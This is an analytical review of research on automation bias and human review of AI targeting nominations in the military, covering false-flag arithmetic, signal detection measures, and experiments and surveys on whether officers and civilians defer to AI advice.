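All of these causes concern outputs that the officer can see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes an earlier problem, in which software decides which options reach the commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give them too little weight. In an exercise he took part in, software was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a role-player lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The software ranked the feed showing him below others with more confident matches. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested he had left.

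If this is the cause, training officers to be sceptical will not help much, because everything on the screen may be correct. Researchers would also miss the problem if they counted only wrong approvals. They would need to count the targets and innocent explanations that the software left out. One exercise cannot show how common such omissions are. Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, but the commander can ask them what they left out and why.

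Responsibility can also spread along a chain of people. The analyst may assume that the software has checked the target, the lawyer that the analyst has, and the commander that both have. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. If this is why people defer, adding more people to the chain would probably make each person check less.

Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to make them defer less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots use airline-type cockpit automation and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. A signature block on an approval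 form is more like the accountability imposed in the experiment than a personal sense of duty.

The last cause is that the organisation wants speed. Talbert warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Users in *Looks Fine to Me* felt similar pressure from competitors, and one said that people who did not use AI tools would fall behind. Orders can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues compare two similar American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while a Navy training manual warned AEGIS crews that their identification equipment might be malfunctioning. If orders and incentives are the cause, units with the same software but different orders or incentives should differ in how much they defer, and their behaviour should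 change when their orders do.

### Bias in the officer or a decision by the command

Strike records would look the same whether an officer approved a wrong nomination out of automation bias or knew that one nomination in ten was wrong and approved them all because the command had accepted that rate in exchange for speed.

Officers may defer because they over-trust the system or because their orders accept its errors. One way to tell which is to ask them, before they start, how many of the next 100 nominations they expect to be wrong, and then compare their answers with the true number and with what their orders allow. If they expect one and the true number is ten, better information might change what they do. If they expect ten and their orders allow ten, training them to trust the system less would not address the cause, because only a new order would change the outcome. Responsibility also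 differs between the two cases. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that institutions, not individuals under fire, should settle the balance between missed threats and harmed civilians in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement.

A command can only make that choice properly if it understands the error rate it is accepting.

### How a 5 per cent error rate can make most flags wrong

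Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 3 per cent are combatants. A scoring system flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 27,000 combatants and 48,500 civilians, so only about 36 per cent of its flags are right. A commander who hears the initial figures might instead conclude that at least nine flags in ten are right.

The system flags 27,000 of the 30,000 combatants (90 per cent) and 48,500 of the 970,000 civilians (5 per cent). Of the 75,500 people flagged, about 36 per cent are combatants. The rest of the table changes one assumption at a time, and all of its numbers are invented.

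| Combatants among adults | Civilians wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 27,000 | 48,500 | about 36% |
| 3% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 74% |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | about 15% |

The software is 18 times as likely to flag a combatant as a civilian (90 ÷ 5). But civilians outnumber combatants by about 32 to 1, so most of the people it flags are civilians. The software is just as good in the last row as in the first, but the share of correct flags drops by more than half because there are fewer combatants to find. An army that tested its system in a district with many combatants could get a much worse result in the next district without any fault in the software.

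Cutting false positives from 5 per cent to 1 per cent while still finding 90 per cent of combatants would take better data or a better model, not just a higher threshold.

### What a review stops and how long it takes

A flag becomes dangerous when someone nominates the person or place and an officer approves. The number of mistakes that survive the officer's review is:

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

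If 10 per cent of 100 daily nominations are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer approves 5 wrong nominations a day (100 × 0.10 × 0.50). If the nominations came straight from the first row of the table, about 64 would be wrong, and the same reviewer would approve about 32 of them.

Raising the catch rate usually takes more time per review. One hundred reviews take about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each and nearly 17 hours at 10 minutes each, which is more than one person can do in a day. An army that wants 10-minute reviews has to assign more reviewers or accept fewer nominations. Checking all 75,500 flags at 10 minutes each would take one person working 40 hours a week about six years.

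The formula also shows when more accurate software leads to more mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while AI triples its workload, so that harmful approvals rise by half. With the same changes, the targeting cell would handle 300 nominations a day, 5 per cent of them wrong. If the reviewer still caught half of the errors, wrong approvals would rise from 5 to 7.5 a day. If the tripled workload left a third of the time for each nomination and the catch rate fell to 20 per cent, wrong approvals would rise to 12 a day.

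Complacency does the most damage where the human check was good to begin with. If a system's error rate halves and the workload stays constant, more errors get through only if the share the reviewer misses more than doubles. That cannot happen with a reviewer who catches half the errors, because even if they stopped checking, the share missed would only double. But a reviewer who catches 90 per cent would let through more errors than before if their catch rate fell below 80 per cent.

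### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, together they let through 25 per cent of them (0.5 × 0.5). If they miss exactly the same errors, they let through 50 per cent, the same as one reviewer. On a day with ten wrong nominations, they would approve 2.5 of them on average in the first case and 5 in the second.

Reviewers miss the same errors when they read the same faulty record. If a database still lists a clinic as a barracks, a second officer who opens the entry will see a barracks too. Shared working conditions can have a similar effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* warns that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same tendency to answer "no", so combining their judgments does not cancel their errors.

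Experiments suggest that adding a second person helps less than one might expect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them.

Even people who have not seen the AI's answer can make the same mistakes, because cases that mislead software often mislead people too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten civilian datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. They tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47 per cent of the time.

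The arrangement still beat ordinary AI advice by about 4.5 percentage points overall, because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and tie-breakers usually backed it when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. A targeting cell worried about striking civilians might not accept that in return for a better average, though a clinic might.

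A second check catches far more errors when it uses different evidence. Suppose everyone flagged in the first row of the table is given a second test that is equally accurate but whose errors are independent of the first test's. It would confirm the flags on 24,300 combatants and 2,425 civilians, raising the share of correct flags from 36 to about 91 per cent. If the second test instead analyses the same call records in the same way, the share stays at 36 per cent.

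### Questioning better and rejecting more

An army worried about over-trust could tell its officers to reject more nominations, which would stop some bad strikes but also discard sound nominations. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily the reviewer rejects outputs in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI.

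The ability to tell them apart has the symbol d′ (pronounced "d prime"). For a reviewer of nominations:

d′ = z(share of wrong nominations rejected) − z(share of sound nominations rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84, and 20 per cent becomes −0.84. A reviewer who rejects the same share of wrong nominations as of sound ones has a d′ of zero, however large that share is.

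The table returns to the earlier example of 100 nominations, ten of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped, of 10 | Sound ones rejected, of 90 | Correct decisions, of 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 20 at random | 2 | 18 | 74 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 5 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| Checks evidence, rejects 20 | 8 | 12 | 86 | 1.95 |
| Checks evidence, demands stronger proof | about 9 | 27 | 72 | 1.95 |

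The second reviewer catches more errors than the first but also rejects 27 more sound nominations, and has no better judgment. The last reviewer judges as well as the third but sets a higher standard of proof. Overall accuracy does not show these differences. The last reviewer makes slightly fewer correct decisions than the one who rejects 20 at random, but stops more than four times as many bad nominations. An officer who approved everything would score 90, higher than anyone in the table. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluations that report only accuracy or agreement with the AI, because a system's design can change how much evidence its users require without changing either figure.

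In Berger and colleagues' data, people were both reluctant to accept advice and poor at judging it. When the AI disagreed with their first judgment, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. That is a d′ of only about 0.4, where 0 would mean they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the rejections came from a general reluctance to change one's mind, so soldiers who reject a lot of AI advice may be no better at questioning it than soldiers who approve nearly all of it.

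How much proof to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how common real targets are. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes this for a person using an automated module that classifies targets. In the invented territory, if striking a civilian and missing a combatant counted as equally bad, an attack would need evidence at least 32 times as likely to appear for a combatant as for a civilian. The flag is only 18 times as likely. If striking a civilian counted as ten times worse, the evidence would have to be about 320 times as likely. Statisticians can calculate these thresholds, but someone with authority has to decide how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to miss a combatant.

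### Whether the last minute is the wrong place to catch errors

Santoro concludes that a person who overrides the software just before a strike is the least reliable protection against its errors. He gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. An operator who sees a white van can judge it by little more than its movements, its timing and how it compares with local traffic. Santoro argues that engineers can put those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person, and that otherwise the operator is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by saying that one tired person with seconds to decide is unlikely to handle a situation too new for a system trained on extensive data.

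*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a case where human intervention does harm. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can.

The arithmetic largely supports Santoro. Cutting the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 5 to 1 per cent would remove 38,800 false flags before any officer saw them. A late reviewer who caught half of the original 48,500 false flags would remove only 24,250, and would have to examine all 75,500 flags.

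A catapult launch is the same problem every time, and the crew knows within seconds whether it worked. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines can replace human decisions where the problem is well defined and data are plentiful, but that these conditions are rare in war. Engineers cannot train a model on the cues around a white van if they have only a few dozen vans with confirmed contents.

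Santoro's argument also depends on the operator having, in his words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". But sometimes the operator does have more, as when a patrol radios that a family has just walked into the building, or the van stops and lets out schoolchildren. No designer could have corrected that error a month earlier, because the nomination was right until a minute ago. The operator can respond by holding fire without working out what the van is, although that can also lead to deaths if the van is carrying a bomb towards a checkpoint.

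The value of a late check therefore depends on where the errors come from. If seven of a day's ten wrong nominations come from old records and three from changes in the last hour, correcting the database can remove at most seven. Only someone watching at the end can catch the other three, and that person is more likely to catch them when there are three errors to find instead of ten.

Santoro keeps people near the fighting as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is drifting from its expected behaviour. They would still have to check some individual targets, because nobody can tell that a system's error rate has doubled without finding out which of its outputs were wrong.

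## Experiments on following wrong advice

A last check protects civilians only if the person making it overrules the software when it is wrong. Researchers can measure how often people do this by letting them answer a task and then giving them advice known to be wrong. Several teams have run versions of this test with simulated military decisions, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, people changed their answer about two times in three when a robot disagreed with them. In another, cadets made about the same decisions on whether to shoot as they would have without any AI. The results differ partly because people behaved differently and partly because the teams counted different things.

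### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of deference, in an experiment that simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. They had no time limit for answering and were never told whether they were right.

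The robot introduced itself as a fallible partner that could process such images. It could not, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. To make the stakes feel serious, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. They also explained that any enemies left alive would harm civilians, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

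| | Students in a laboratory (135) | American adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group was less accurate than random guessing. Accuracy fell mostly in those rounds, which were half of the total, so the robot lowered the two groups' accuracy over all 12 rounds by roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. Participants' decisions to fire or withdraw also went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online.

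The robot mostly swayed people who were already unsure. In the laboratory, those who gave way had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average before the robot spoke, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Those who gave way were no more confident afterwards, at 48, so they fired or withdrew on its advice while still in doubt.

This is over-trust by definition, because the robot's advice was worthless. But it may have been reasonable given what participants believed. A participant might be right 72 per cent of the time and think the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If that belief were true, the two would disagree in about 37 of 100 rounds and the robot would be right in about 22 of those, so changing the answer would be the better bet. With the actual robot, the participant was right in about 72 per cent of disagreements and should never have changed.

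The online participants rated the robot above themselves at the task, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was this belief, which they had little chance to correct. The robot disagreed with them in six of 12 rounds, which is hard to distinguish from the four or five disagreements a good robot would have produced, and it always agreed in the practice round. A targeting cell that is not told the error rate of its new software is in much the same position.

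Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that they did not recruit people with military expertise. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. People changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid that talked and gestured.

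### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Future officers did much better in an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did a task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer.

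The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. In the five harder rounds, they could hide one of the three features completely, so participants had no sure way to check the advice. They therefore measured over-trust only in the five easier rounds, where participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. The stakes were low. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey, and the researchers did not suggest to participants that children might die.

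In the 2022 experiment, people with a little background in AI over-trusted it most, and those with the most background were better calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course. The evidence is weaker for people with the most background. Only 25 of the 9,000 people correctly answered both questions about how AI works, so the result for that group is based mainly on people who reported experience with AI or had read about it, not on tested knowledge.

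For a fairer comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people from the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task: in five practice rounds without time pressure, they got 77 per cent right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to listen to an adviser. The cadets' advantage remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI. But five rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the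 effect of skill.

The two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all training for the US Army, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

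In this comparison, AI background made no detectable difference after the model accounted for each person's group. This does not contradict the 2022 result, because the model fitted a straight line, which could miss a curve that rises and then falls.

### What the percentages are shares of

Kahn and colleagues report two pairs of figures for following wrong advice, and the second pair is about twice the first. In the first pair, the figure for cadets is 3.9 per cent, or 20 of 516 trials. Those 516 appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The second pair covers only trials in which the AI was wrong. For these, the model predicts that cadets follow the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, with margins of error of about four and three percentage points respectively.

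Even these figures include people whom the AI could not have misled. If a cadet first called a friendly aircraft an enemy and the AI agreed, the cadet was already wrong before seeing its advice. A stricter measure would count only trials in which the person's first answer was right and the AI contradicted it. The study does not report that measure, but the practice scores allow a rough estimate.

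| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Civilians who did |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which the AI was wrong (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The estimate assumes that people were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice. If the civilians' accuracy rose to 65 per cent in those rounds, their figure would drop to about 28 per cent. The bottom row is the closest to what Holbrook and colleagues measured, because both count only cases of disagreement. The gap between the two experiments is therefore smaller than it looks, at about 10 or 35 per cent against 58 or 67 per cent rather than 3.9 per cent against 67 per cent.

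The most useful number for a targeting cell is the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong identifications that people end up rejecting. On the same rough assumptions, it was about 69 per cent for cadets and about 34 per cent for civilians. The cadets' rate is below 92 per cent, even though they followed wrong advice only 8 per cent of the time, because the 8 per cent leaves out cases where a cadet made the same mistake as the AI. Most of the errors that got past the cadets were ones where they had misread the aircraft themselves, and greater scepticism about AI would not have helped with those.

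### Why the 45 per cent "aversion" figure is unreliable

The West Point study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than over-trust, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. The trial counts suggest that these figures overstate how often people rejected good advice. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, and this seems to include people who had already given the correct answer.

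The total suggests that the researchers included rounds in which the AI did not contradict the cadet. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520, close to the 516 in the study. If the researchers had kept only the rounds with a contradiction, the total should have been much smaller.

The study's 229 cases of aversion also seem too many to all be real rejections of correct advice. The AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, or about 258, so cadets would have had to start with a wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those trials. Their initial answers were wrong less than a quarter of the time.

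Under this method, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and ignored every wrong suggestion would score about 50 per cent for aversion. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If it also counts agreement with the AI as aversion, that would undermine their conclusions that aversion was more common than over-trust and that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice.

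The true rate could be quite different in the two groups. About 29 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice ended with a cadet switching to it. If 77 per cent of first answers were right, about 59 of those trials began with a wrong answer, so cadets accepted the correction about half the time they needed it. This estimate is little better than a guess, because if the cadets had by chance received 20 more or 20 fewer trials with correct advice, the 29 would become 49 or 9. The researchers could settle this by publishing separate results for people whose first answer was right and people whose first answer was wrong.

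### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Experiments that compared AI and human advice give little evidence that people defer more to software than to a colleague, although much of the worry about automation bias assumes they do. West Point cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For matched civilians, the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference between AI and human advice was statistically significant. The study's summary table gives higher overall rates of switching, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, so these comparisons are safer to use than the rates themselves.

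The cadets responded much more to what the researchers told them about the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In the experiment, though, the researchers set right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so cadets who relied on the description were misled about the adviser's accuracy. How well this habit works depends on the quality of the information that a supplier or a headquarters provides.

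A longer study also found that human and machine advisers had similar influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a command-post simulation. The adviser, a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21, helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. At the end, each cadet had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians and losing about six million soldiers to saving all the soldiers and losing about four million civilians.

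After the cadets had chosen, the adviser sent a written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, putting civilians first, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. About half of the 30 ended up back at their original choice.

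The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study did not test whether cadets follow wrong advice. It does suggest that many cadets will change even a decision about who should die when a familiar adviser recommends it, and will change it again when the next recommendation arrives. In a command post, the order in which staff present their recommendations could therefore affect the outcome. No cadets answered the question again without receiving advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked twice. The groups were also too small for the study to reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points between the robot's persuasiveness and the person's.

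### Israeli personnel and AI-sourced strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), the largest of these studies on military personnel, found that participants trusted AI less than they trusted people. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel. The researchers closely replicated the screen of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer more to target intelligence from an AI or from human analysts.

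Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially when they expected heavy civilian harm. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

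These results count against a common assumption among lawyers and ethicists that soldiers will naturally treat a computer's advice as final. The sample is far larger than in the cadet experiments, and the screen is closer to what a targeting officer sees than a set of aircraft outlines is. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, which could be small and still be statistically significant in a sample this large. With 500 people judging each source, for example, a gap of about six percentage points would be enough.

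However, the experiments measured approval, not whether participants could tell a good nomination from a bad one. People can prefer human sources and still approve nominations from both humans and AI almost automatically. For example, officers who approved 97 per cent of strikes proposed by human analysts and 90 per cent of those proposed by an AI would show a clear aversion to AI in this kind of study, but they might not have checked any of the AI's nominations.

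*Black Box Warfare* also uses the word "aversion" differently from the rest of the research. It means approving fewer strikes when the source is an AI, which does not necessarily mean rejecting the better advice. If the AI makes more mistakes than human analysts, approving fewer of its nominations is good calibration.

The same problem affects the study's finding about explanations. The researchers added "explainable AI" features, which show the information behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the aversion shrank with these features and evaluations became more thoughtful. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

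Fuller information may well help an officer judge a nomination, but a smaller gap between AI and human sources does not show that it did. An explanation is an improvement if it persuades officers to approve sound nominations they would have rejected, but lives will be lost if it makes a wrong nomination look better supported. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. To find out which effect is stronger in targeting, researchers would have to attach explanations to nominations they know are wrong and count how many people still approve them.

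### When the weapon is in plain view

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a case in which people could see for themselves what the AI was describing. They asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The stranger might carry a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainees could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

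Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels like those of an image-labelling system, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to whether trainees made the right decision. The researchers attribute this to trainees being confident in what they could see and giving the labels little weight.

The trainees made 972 decisions in total. If a third of these involved wrong labels, a third involved right ones, and trainees were correct about 90 per cent of the time, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points, which would matter across thousands of decisions.

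*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the project by the same team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), concludes that some of the ethical concern about such labels is premature and that some of the optimism may also be unfounded. The team limits this finding to fairly simple situations in which users trust their own eyes. In such situations, a gunner who can clearly see a rifle loses nothing by ignoring a label that reads "rifle". The limit matters because armies buy image-labelling software largely for situations in which users cannot trust their own eyes, such as hours of drone video or a truck that is 24 pixels long.

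### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants | What the researchers counted | Result | Could people check the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 online adults | Changing an answer when a robot disagreed at random | 58%; 67% | No, the symbol had gone |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets; 702 civilians | Switching to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8%; 18% | Yes, against a guide |
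| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Changing a moral judgment after advice | 48% | There was no right answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approving a strike from an AI or a human source | Lower approval for AI | The study did not measure error detection |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | No detectable effect | Yes, the object was on the screen |

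Whether people could check the advice explains more of the pattern than anything else in the table. They deferred most when the evidence had disappeared and they had to rely on memory. They deferred less when they could compare an aircraft with a guide, and did not noticeably defer when the gun or camera was in front of them. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so this ordering alone is weak evidence for the explanation. Holbrook and colleagues' results support it more directly, because within a single task the people who felt unsure were the ones who deferred.

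If this is right, the same analyst could doubt one part of a file and too easily believe another. An analyst who can see the two masts on the building would probably reject a label that called them trees. The experiments suggest that the same analyst would more readily accept the label "probable command post", which no photograph can confirm, although no one has tested this with real targeting files.

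Evidence on the screen helps people reject wrong advice only if they know how to read it, so its effect depends on the difficulty of the task and the person's skill. The civilians in the aircraft experiment had the same guide as the cadets but were close to guessing in practice, and they followed wrong advice about twice as often.

Committing to an answer first probably makes people harder to sway. In Berger and colleagues' civilian data, people were generally reluctant to change their minds, and three of the military studies collected a first answer before giving any advice. Targeting staff often see the software's label before forming a view, so those studies may understate how much staff would defer to it. But commitment doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first and still deferred most of the time, while the Australian trainees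 saw the labels from the start and ignored them.

Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing, but not necessarily more careful about the AI. The Israeli participants' aversion to AI was strongest when they expected heavy civilian harm. Similarly, Holbrook and colleagues found that when the robot disagreed with participants, they were more willing to change an identification from "enemy" to "civilian" than from "civilian" to "enemy". But they were still relying on a robot whose advice was random. This caution protects civilians when the AI wrongly recommends a strike, but not when the AI wrongly reports that nobody else is in the building.

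None of these studies varied only the time available, so they do not measure how much a few extra minutes would help. The harder aircraft rounds, for example, differed from the easier ones both in time and in how much of the aircraft participants could see. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had unlimited time and deferred the most, perhaps because they had nothing left to look at. More time should help an officer who can open the source image or call the patrol, but an officer who has only the AI's conclusion can do little with the extra time.

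### Twelve decisions or two hundred

All of these experiments asked for only a few judgments from people who were safe and probably rested. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. None of the experiments tested people at the end of a night shift, under fire, or after approving a hundred nominations that day. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale with a human-led process that might find 100 targets in a year and an AI system that could propose 50 a day.

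Errors were also unusually common. The AI was wrong about half the time in the aircraft trials, and the robot's opinions were no better than chance. A system in military service would presumably be wrong less often, and people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them. The experiments may therefore overstate how vigilant people would be at work. But the risk of real deaths could make officers more careful than students were with a simulated missile.

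None of these studies measured errors of omission, in which people miss something the software failed to mention. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. In the other studies, researchers showed participants each person or building and asked for a decision, so nobody had to notice a target or a family unprompted. The best experimental evidence on these errors is still Skitka's flight simulator study, in which students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one.

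None of the experiments included a commander who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues recognise that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test could give each officer 200 nominations in a shift, ten of them wrong, and let officers check the source evidence, which would take some time. Half of the teams could work to a quota and half without one. Each officer would see only ten errors in a shift, so the researchers would need about ten officer-shifts in each group to estimate the share of errors caught to within roughly ten percentage points, and more if that share varied a lot between officers.

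## What officers, policymakers and the public say they trust

Senior officers and officials, who answer in part to voters, decide which targeting systems an army buys, how many targets it wants, and how much checking the rules require. Most people who took part in the experiments do not make these decisions. Researchers have studied officers, officials and voters mostly through opinion surveys. These can show what people say they would accept and which facts about a system change their answers, but not what they would do with a nomination on the screen and three minutes left to decide. People's answers can even mislead, as with Skitka's students, who relied heavily on an aid they underrated.

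### Officers at the US war colleges

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on senior officers. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate invented systems whose features vary at random.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. They then read nine descriptions of the technology, which randomly varied nine features: where it operates, its purpose, its precision, how much control humans keep, how many civilians die, how many soldiers it saves, how much it contributes to the mission, who regulates it and which other country has it. The officers rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted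 the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Mixing the features at random isolates the effect of each one on trust. Systems with maximum precision were, on average, no deadlier and no better regulated than systems with moderate precision, so apart from chance, any gap in trust between them comes from precision. Average trust was 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision, a difference of 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale. The method also gives officers less reason to offer a socially acceptable answer, because they never have to say directly how many civilian deaths they would tolerate. However, it produces some combinations that make no sense, and Lushenko himself gives the example of a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

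| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of striking | +0.07 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
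| Platform; other countries using it | Any | No clear effect |

The officers trusted systems that share control with a person more than manually operated ones, and they trusted fully autonomous systems least. Their trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes.

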